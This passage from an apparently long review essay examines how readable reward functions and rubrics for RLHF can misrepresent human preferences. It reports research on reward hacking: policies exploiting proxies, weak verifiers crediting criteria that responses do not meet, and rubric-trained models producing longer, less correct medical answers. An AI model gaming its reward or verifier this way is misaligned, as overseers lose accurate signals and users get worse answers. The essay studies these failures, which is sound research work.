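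Kim and Seo trained policies on this formula and on simpler versions of it, and scored the policies' responses with StarlingRM-34B, a large opaque reward model used as a stand-in for people's judgement. When they rewarded length alone, the Starling score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell, even as the length reward kept rising. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the rank correlation over training between the reward and the Starling score was −0.66 for length alone, 0.86 for the product of length, distinctness and relevance, and 0.99 for the full formula.

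The full formula nevertheless predicted individual choices poorly. It scored 59.5 on RewardBench, compared with 85.1 for Starling and 70.6 for UltraRM-13B, another opaque reward model. Yet on one set of training prompts, the policy trained on the formula won 37.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 34.1% for the policy trained on UltraRM and 44.0% for the one trained on Starling. With the HH-RLHF prompts, UltraRM's policy won 28.0% and the formula's won 23.4%.

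A reward function can evidently be bad at choosing between two given answers and still improve a policy. Perhaps a weak policy improves mostly by giving fuller, relevant answers, while the benchmark also includes subtle errors and safety questions. Kim and Seo leave the reason open, and they claim success only for general helpfulness. Their result also depends on automatic judges, which tend to favour long answers. The formula needs reference answers, which an ordinary reward model does not need.

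Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added readable features to opaque models that otherwise used only the text. The features were response length, toxicity, a sign of refusal and similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding each feature on its own gave 0.80 for toxicity, 0.79 for similarity, 0.77 for length and 0.76 for refusal.

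This improvement is large, considering how poorly the features distinguish chosen from rejected responses on their own. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal rate was 72–73% for both. Such a high rate suggests that the indicator counts much besides refusals. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the features matter mainly through their interactions. However, the separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the 0.10 from using all four, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another. Each feature could still interact with the text, since the model multiplies the features with the network's internal numbers, but nobody can read that part of the reward. The higher AUC therefore shows that readable features can improve an opaque model, but doesn't show that they can replace it.

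### What the features leave unpredicted

Noise in people's choices limits how well any model can predict them. Suppose that in every pair, people choose the better response 70% of the time. A reward function that always scores the better response higher will have an AUC of only 0.70. A low AUC is therefore not enough to show that a description is incomplete.

But noise can't explain why a reward model predicts new choices better than the readable features do, because noise is unpredictable. The reward model must be picking up some pattern that the features miss. Noise may explain much of the gap between the reward model's average of 0.766 and a perfect score, though the reward model could also be missing patterns. Movva and colleagues found that a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, generally did no better.

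A model without information about who is choosing can't distinguish disagreement between people from noise. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate weight on this feature for each annotator, using 16 of that person's conversations. The AUC improved by up to 1.1%, which is small but comes from personalizing a single feature.

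Studying a single judge removes disagreement between annotators. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same method to the choices that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each made on 27,734 pairs. The readable features predicted these choices with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66, no better than for people. Features from networks trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of those 32 features had names that passed the check, compared with 18 for the readable method. At least for these judges, most of what the readable features missed was predictable.

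The short list may lack some features, but adding more of the same kind doesn't seem to help. Movva and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 and found no improvement in AUC. The missing information may instead be something the embeddings barely represent, such as whether an answer is correct.

Interactions are the other likely explanation, especially interactions with the prompt. Giving direct advice is good when someone asks for a recipe and bad when they ask how to hurt somebody, but the formula gives direct advice the same weight in both cases. Wedgwood and colleagues' networks took the prompt as input and could combine it with the responses in complicated ways, which may be why they did so much better. This problem should be particularly severe in HH-RLHF, because its annotators chose the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other. Findeis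 and colleagues found that principles learned from either part transferred poorly to the other.

Movva and colleagues tested this by combining prompt and response in the formula that uses all the embedding numbers. On HH-RLHF, its AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789. Their way of combining prompt and response may have been too simple, or the reward model may use information that the embeddings lack. Most of the gap is therefore unexplained on HH-RLHF, where it is widest and where many comparisons concern harmful requests.

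## How can a simple reward function hide what it gets wrong?

A short reward function can fit the preference data well, and contain only terms that look sensible, while still misrepresenting what people want. It may omit a quality, attribute the effect of an unlisted quality to a listed one, combine qualities in the wrong form, or average over people who want different things. These errors may do little harm while researchers only use the function to predict choices. The harm starts when they train a policy to optimise it, because the policy can then earn more reward by sacrificing whatever the function leaves out.

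### Qualities left off the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a reward function includes only some of the things a person values. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The policy keeps changing the world to increase the reward, which depends only on the included attributes.

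Suppose an assistant divides nine units of effort among accuracy (a), clarity (b) and caution (c), so a + b + c = 9. The value to the user is √a + √b + √c, but the reward is only √a + √b. The table shows a policy that starts out too cautious.

| Effort (a, b, c) | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7) | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The reward rises throughout, but the value rises only until effort is equal and then falls below where it started. Anyone who checked the policy halfway would have found the reward working. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this pattern, in which optimising a stand-in first helps and then hurts, occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments.

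Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the policy settles at some state, every attribute the reward function omits has fallen to its minimum. If caution were still above its minimum, the policy could get more reward by lowering it slightly and shifting that effort to accuracy, so it would not have settled. This is not necessarily disastrous for the user, who still gets a value of 4.24 in the example when caution falls to zero.

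Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unachievable or bad. If the condition holds, optimising any continuous reward function that rises with the attributes it names but omits at least one other eventually takes utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails too, since some incomplete reward can then be optimised while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

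The condition holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last but takes the same amount of resources. If we replace each square root in the example with −e^(−x), shortages hurt far more than surpluses help. The policy then ends at a value of about −1 if caution cannot go below 0, but about −22,000 if caution can fall to −10, which we might read as recklessness.

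The theorem depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a particular policy. The first is that improving the qualities the reward function names means giving up some of those it omits. Leaving out politeness may therefore be harmless if a policy can be polite without lowering its score. The second is that the policy keeps optimising, whereas the distance penalty in RLHF stops it early. But many omissions plausibly meet the first assumption, because an answer of limited length can't include everything, and a rubric that lists only merits, with no penalties, lets a policy sacrifice anything it doesn't mention.

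Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete list can be safe if someone keeps revising it. When accuracy, clarity and caution are at (1, 1, 7), an extra unit of accuracy or clarity is worth more than an extra unit of caution, so optimizing a reward that includes only those two improves the outcome. At (3, 3, 3), an extra unit of each is worth the same, and the person should change the list or stop. This works if the policy wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A readable function is easy to revise, but the person still has to monitor caution, which the function omits.

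### A listed quality that stands in for another

People may notice that a reward function omits a quality if the omission makes it predict preferences badly. Often it still predicts well, because a listed quality serves as a proxy for the missing one.

Suppose annotators rate answers purely on correctness, but the reward function measures only confidence. If ratings and confidence are both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, a least-squares fit gives confidence a weight of 0.8 and explains 64% of the variance in the ratings. A policy that learns to sound one standard deviation more confident without being right more often then raises its reward by 0.8, but the annotators would rate its answers no higher.

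The sign of the weight can be wrong as well. When the annotators care about both qualities,

fitted weight on confidence = true weight on confidence + (true weight on correctness × correlation)

If people give correctness a weight of 1 and slightly dislike confidence for its own sake, with a weight of −0.2, the fitted weight on confidence in a function that omits correctness is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. A reader would conclude that people like confident answers. Unlike in the length and thoroughness example, both true weights could be recovered from the data if the function included correctness.

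Tien and colleagues produced this error in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. With all the relevant information, a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons succeeded 97% of the time. When they hid information about the food from both the reward function and the policy, success fell to 4%. The new reward put more weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the task was still possible.

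A developer who spots a stand-in may try to penalise it, but the policy can then move to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token (a unit of text about the size of a short word). As they increased the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and that reward models favour confident answers.

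Their measure of sycophancy did not change significantly, so a penalty does not affect every other fault, though it might affect sycophancy in another setting. They also examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a policy might shorten its replies by becoming more flattering.

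Better comparison data can make a reward function rely less on a stand-in for what people want, such as confidence in place of correctness. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that training on ties, or pairs of answers judged equally good, reduces reliance on irrelevant features overall. If two answers are equally correct but one is more confident, judging them a tie is direct evidence against rewarding confidence. However, someone must already suspect the stand-in to collect such ties on purpose.

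#### Means that look like ends

The stand-in may be something people actually approve of. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that give credit for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Its example has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, which gives no reward. From there it can sometimes move to an intermediate state, which carries a 1-point penalty, and then to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

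Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives 1 point for the intermediate state instead of taking one away. The full cycle then earns 21 points, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The policy therefore stays there forever and loses 1 true point per step, the worst possible result.

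Marklund and colleagues define a state's value as the reward the agent can expect from there on, relative to its average. They prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, leads to this worst result if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to return to. They also explain how value can get into the reward. If people choose between single steps by where those steps lead, but the developer assumes they choose by immediate reward, the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant. Knox and colleagues' example of the car near the wall raises the same problem of what people judge when they compare clips.

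In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A therapist rewarded for each success might keep asking patients to resist for only a minute and never cure them.

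A readable reward function might well include the line "patient resisted the compulsion: +1". Most readers would approve, because resisting a compulsion is good. They would miss the fault unless they checked whether the policy can earn the point repeatedly without making progress, which depends on the environment as much as on the function. This problem should matter less for a language model that receives one reward for a whole response.

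Fitted rewards can also misrepresent ignorance as preference. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe someone who would rather buy coffee at a bakery but can reach it only through an unlocked building. If she assumes the building is locked, she'll go to a fast food restaurant instead, and an observer who thinks she knows she can walk through it will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

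In maze simulations of this problem, a method that inferred only a person's preferences became confident in the wrong ones, while a method that also inferred which shortcuts the person recognised identified the right ones. Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to those of the second method. The simulations used demonstrations instead of comparisons, but annotators comparing answers can also choose one because they don't know about a better option or a hidden flaw.

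### Qualities that cannot make up for one another

A reward function can include every quality that matters and still combine them wrongly. In a weighted sum, any quality can make up for any other. If accuracy and friendliness both have a weight of 1, an extra point of friendliness can offset a lost point of accuracy, no matter how inaccurate the answer already is.

Decision analysts worked out long ago when a sum is appropriate. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the condition for three or more attributes, citing a popular textbook that began as Raiffa and Keeney's 1975 manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. Technicalities aside, a sum with a separate term for each attribute can represent someone's preferences if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This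 means that, for any group of attributes, the person's ranking of combinations within the group does not depend on the level at which the other attributes are fixed.

A reward function that gives completeness a single weight can't capture that people want complete instructions for baking bread but not for making a bomb. Suppose 90% of the comparisons concern harmless requests, where people always choose the complete answer, and the rest concern dangerous requests, where they always choose the vague one. If completeness is the only difference within each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a weight of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The function then predicts a 90% chance that people will choose the complete bomb instructions, although nobody does.

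Meeting the independence condition is not enough, because the separate scores also have to be on the right scales. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who values a life at

quality of life × √years × (a function of yearly consumption)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the condition holds. But an analyst who asks about each attribute separately will probably miss the logarithms. If the analyst asks what quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally say 0.6. The correct midpoint for the sum is 0.45, and the analyst can find it only by asking how many years the person would give up for each improvement.

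Consider what happens if the analyst adds the natural answers. With consumption held fixed, quality ranging from 0.2 to 1, lifespan from 0 to 50 years, and equal weights,

score = 0.5 × (quality − 0.2)/0.8 + 0.5 × √(years/50)

Suppose a person values a health outcome by multiplying years of life by quality of life, but the reward function uses a weighted sum of the two. The sum scores 18 years at a quality of 0.5 as 0.49 and zero years in perfect health as 0.50. It therefore ranks no life at all above 18 years of moderate health, although the person values zero years at zero. Changing the weights would correct this pair, but no set of weights would make the sum agree with the product in every case.

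Rubrics are open to the same error because they usually add up separate scores. An answer with perfect style and no correct content may outscore a plain, useful one. The sum can still predict preferences well on ordinary data, because a product changes almost like a sum when every quality stays within a narrow range. The comparisons may therefore not reveal the problem until a policy produces an extreme answer.

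A readable reward function does not have to be a weighted sum. Kim and Seo's formula multiplies length, distinctness and relevance, so an irrelevant answer gets nothing for being long. A decision tree can check whether a request is dangerous before it rewards completeness. Both are about as easy to read as a weighted sum. The wrong functional form is probably the easiest of the faults considered here to find by reading, since a reader can invent an extreme answer and work out its score.

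### Averaging over people who disagree

Fitting a single reward function to many people's choices also means resolving their disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the usual method does this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward function, such as who is choosing or what instructions they received.

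"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. Suppose information about the grant is worth −1 to each of the 80% who don't need it and +10 to each of the 20% who do. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But in 80% of comparisons people choose the answer without it, so the fitted reward for including it is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Someone reading this weight would learn that most users dislike the information, but not how much the others need it.

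With more than two responses, the usual method does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of a response = average probability that people choose it over another response

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function that can give each response any score. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.7. C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, so its count is 0.2. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

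B may well be the better compromise, but A would have won if the developer had never collected C, which everyone thinks is worse than B. The reward function therefore reflects which alternatives happened to be in the data as well as what people want, and nobody can see this by reading the function. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count.

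The ranking does agree with average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each response. These conditions clearly don't hold in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, because a person who slightly prefers an answer makes the same choice as a person who desperately needs it.

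The theorem does not apply exactly to a short weighted sum, because such a function cannot assign each response an arbitrary score. It still has to average over the context it leaves out, and with fewer inputs it leaves out more. An opaque model given a user's whole message might detect that the user needs financial help.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of harmful averaging in HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate sets of choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both.

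They then trained models to predict a range of possible rewards for each response. Responses that satisfy one goal and violate the other should get a wide range. In one version, scoring each response near the bottom of its range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A readable reward function could also report a range next to each weight, since a single number doesn't show whether people agreed.

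### Low error and bad behaviour

Developers usually check a reward function on comparisons it has not seen, but this test can miss all the faults described so far. The relevant measure of harm is regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a bound on a reward model's expected error does not, in general, guarantee low regret.

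Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, all equally likely under the starting model, with true rewards between 0 and 1. A reward function gives 999 of them their true reward but gives 10 to a worthless one whose true reward is 0. Its average error is only 10/1,000 = 0.01. If we test it on random pairs of responses, 99.8% of the pairs won't include the worthless one. But a policy that maximises this reward function will always produce the worthless response.

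The distance penalty helps only if it is strong. For the usual penalty, the best policy makes each response more or less likely in proportion to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

The policy gives the worthless response at least 89% of the time with β = 1 and less than 1% of the time with β = 5. But with β = 5 the policy also hardly learns anything, because training increases the probability of the best response relative to the worst correctly scored one by a factor of at most about 1.2.

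Tien and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They trained neural reward functions on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, then used those functions to train policies.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

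In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning let the robot move much faster than in any run the reward function had learned from. Each learned reward also scored the bad policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation does not explain the behaviour. Higher accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour either, as some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy on new comparisons produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

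*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if no setting of the reward model's parameters matches the true reward, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training. Fitting the reward model minimises errors on responses from the starting policy, which may not be the errors that matter once the policy has changed. This is a particular concern for short readable functions, which can rarely match the true reward exactly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-response example in which RLHF makes acceptable answers less common even though the reward looked predictive in training.

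Lamparth and colleagues prove an even stronger limit on what test data can show about attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for length. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The test data, the true reward, and the reward functions before and after the correction are the same. After training, the correction succeeds in one case and overcorrects in another. In the other two, it shifts the bias onto another feature, with a net benefit in only one of them. Because the cases share these inputs, any score calculated from the test data is the same in all four, even if it uses the true reward of every response in that data.

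They also re-examined a published method that corrects for length. Across one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. This overall figure hid an overcorrection, because within individual prompts the four strongest reward models they tested all now favoured shorter answers.

### Would an opaque model be any better?

Opaque models have largely the same faults, as supporters of readable rewards can point out. The reward functions in Tien and colleagues' experiments were neural networks, and so was the reward model in the length experiment. The Borda-count theorem assumes a function that can represent anything. Of these faults, a sufficiently flexible network should avoid only the wrong form, and it still needs the right data to do so.

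There is also evidence that a carefully chosen list of inputs can prevent errors. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, performance on the reaching task improved drastically. In the scratching task, more data and larger networks did not help, but performance rose sharply when they added an input recording whether the robot had successfully scratched. In both cases, they knew what to remove or add because they knew the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help much in the feeding task, because the main error there involved a relevant input. The learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved in one direction, even past the patient's mouth and behind the head, when it should have increased with closeness to the mouth.

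But an opaque model may be less likely to omit something, because it takes the whole response as input and can pick up qualities that no one thought to name. Movva and colleagues' short list of features, for example, missed patterns that a reward model had learned. Those patterns may include both proxies that we would not want a policy to optimise and things people care about.

A readable list of features also lets a reader ask what is missing. This helps with omissions if the reader knows the subject well enough to notice them. It helps less when one feature stands in for another, because a positive weight on confidence doesn't show that confidence is a proxy for correctness. It helps least when conflicting preferences have been averaged, because the disagreement is in the data and the function contains only the result.

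Researchers may be able to search for missing qualities without relying on a reader to imagine them. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions between named concepts that an unnamed one could explain. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles would expect one distance to rise when the other falls. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both, so the two distances seem to contradict each other unless depth is included as a concept.

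To detect this, Parisini and colleagues compare a model that uses the named concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same data. They measure how similarly two concepts affect the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. A pair of named concepts is frustrated by an unnamed feature if

sign of (similarity of the pair) ≠ sign of (similarity of one to the feature × similarity of the other to the feature)

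Here the two distances have a negative similarity to each other. Each also has a negative similarity to depth, so the product of those two similarities is positive and the signs disagree. A reward function might have named concepts for brevity and completeness, which usually conflict, but none for relevance, which can improve both.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on simulated classifiers that predicted whether a buried treasure was within a certain distance. Over 50 simulations of each world, frustration was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one. A simpler measure that ignored the effect on the prediction did not distinguish between the two worlds.

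The flat world also shows that the method can miss an omitted concept. Depth matters there too, because a treasure far below the surface is out of range, and the classifier's named concepts still leave it out. But depth on a flat Earth is unrelated to the distances to the poles, so omitting it creates no contradiction to detect. A reward function that ignores invented sources could pass the test in the same way, if inventing them is unrelated to the qualities it lists.

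## What happens when a model is trained on a readable rubric?

When developers train a language model on a rubric, its rubric score usually rises, and its answers often improve at first. But the score can keep rising after the answers stop improving, or even while they get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) identifies two separate reasons for this. The verifier may give credit for criteria that a response does not meet, or a response may meet the criteria and still be bad in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

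### How a rubric becomes a reward

In this kind of training, each prompt usually has its own rubric. A criterion has a positive weight if the response should do something and a negative weight if the response should avoid it. The verifier answers yes or no for each criterion, and

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

where a negative weight counts by its size. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to call a doctor, 2 for explaining how to take a temperature and 1 for mentioning fluids, and it has a weight of −2 for recommending aspirin. A response that covers temperature and fluids, doesn't recommend aspirin and never mentions a doctor gets (2 + 1 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

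The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, often 16, and training compares their rewards.

Developers rarely fit these rubrics to people's choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a reference answer to each prompt into 7 to 20 criteria, labelled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". They set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also describes fixed principles that apply to every prompt and rubrics that change during training. Experiments with such rubrics show what happens when a policy optimises a readable reward, but they cannot show whether a reward function learned people's preferences correctly from their choices.

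The early results were good. Gunjal and colleagues tested policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with a rubric raised the score by up to 31% over training on a language model's overall rating of each response. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on machine-written rubrics scored about as well as those trained on the physicians' rubrics (35.9% against 34.8%), but they scored only 32.0% when the model writing the rubrics had no reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and in the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored higher as a result. However, the policies also gained up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where exploiting the judge's mistakes could not have helped them.

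### Credit for criteria a response does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues used different judges for training and testing to detect this kind of exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with machine-written rubrics in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results. On responses from the model before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in each subject.

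Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

share of bad credit = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 13 points' worth, the share is 65%.

| Training run | Share of bad credit |
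|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong verifier | stayed at 19–28% |

These figures cover only new credits, so they do not mean that the panel rejected 65% of everything the medical policy got credit for. The share may also rise because fewer real improvements are left to make late in training, even if the answers are not getting worse. But other measures show that the answers did get slightly worse with the weak verifier. On HealthBench, the policy trained with it rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and stayed close to it. The weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no sign that training should stop. Policies with 14 and 32 billion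 parameters showed the same growth in bad credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the causes of 53,447 bad credits. In 36% of cases, the response contained only some of the things the criterion required. In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the response had said it, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better verifier seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

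*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether responses get credit because they meet the criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the criterion from 1,000 responses that had received credit for it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier gives it credit for asking.

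Such mistakes matter because training compares responses within a group. If one response asks for the patient's location and another merely mentions regions, giving both the same credit removes any reason to learn to ask. Fan and Yoon instead have the verifier give three scores for each criterion, and use the lowest:

credit = min(requirement satisfied, required content present, content supported by evidence)

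A response without the required content should then get little credit even if the verifier wrongly marks the requirement as satisfied. The method also revises the rubric during training and rewards responses that let a small model answer factual questions. Together, these changes raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training, and scores on the hardest HealthBench questions by about 3. The same verifier still has to detect that the content is missing, so the method relies on the verifier answering this narrower question more accurately.

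A developer who can't afford a panel of strong judges may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, its size closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The medical model also did better with the criteria in its prompt than after training with the weak verifier. The panel gave the original model 0.75 when it was prompted with the criteria, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without them.

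### Good scores for worse answers

Even a perfect verifier would not fix a rubric that fails to capture overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4% when they rated overall quality without it.

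They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. (The changes are calculated before rounding.)

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics themselves are the likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they reward, and 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

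The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. It met 42.5% of inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 60.4% of the subset about safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%. It met 49.6% of criteria about correctness and avoidance, down slightly from 51.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The theory of omitted qualities predicts this pattern when the listed qualities compete with the unlisted ones for space.

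The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, which makes the fall in factual correctness a little less alarming. When it met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. This is still bad for patients, who are given more false statements that they may believe.

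Because these rubrics were readable, anyone could have counted how many criteria rewarded brevity or accuracy before training, and might have prevented the problem. They would have had to look at the balance of the whole list, though, because each criterion is sensible by itself.

A better verifier also limited the decline in quality. In the medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. On HealthBench questions, the medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoidance, and judges who used them disagreed less often with judges who did not. But the policy had trained on the other rubrics, so this doesn't show that training on better-balanced ones would have prevented the decline.

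These results warrant caution for several reasons. The judges were all language models. They agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but this check did not cover their overall preferences. When rating without the rubric, they were also instructed to rank a short, accurate response above a longer one with several errors. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model, and some patients may prefer a thorough answer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, and their evidence about the cause is correlational. They did not train on a rubric with more weight on avoidance to test whether this removed the decline.

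Rubric scores and human preferences can also rise together. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), practising clinicians compared answers in 97 cases without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred a model trained in simulated clinical encounters to the original Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the average score on a clinical rubric rose from 3.93 to 4.43 after training.

### Criteria that must hold together

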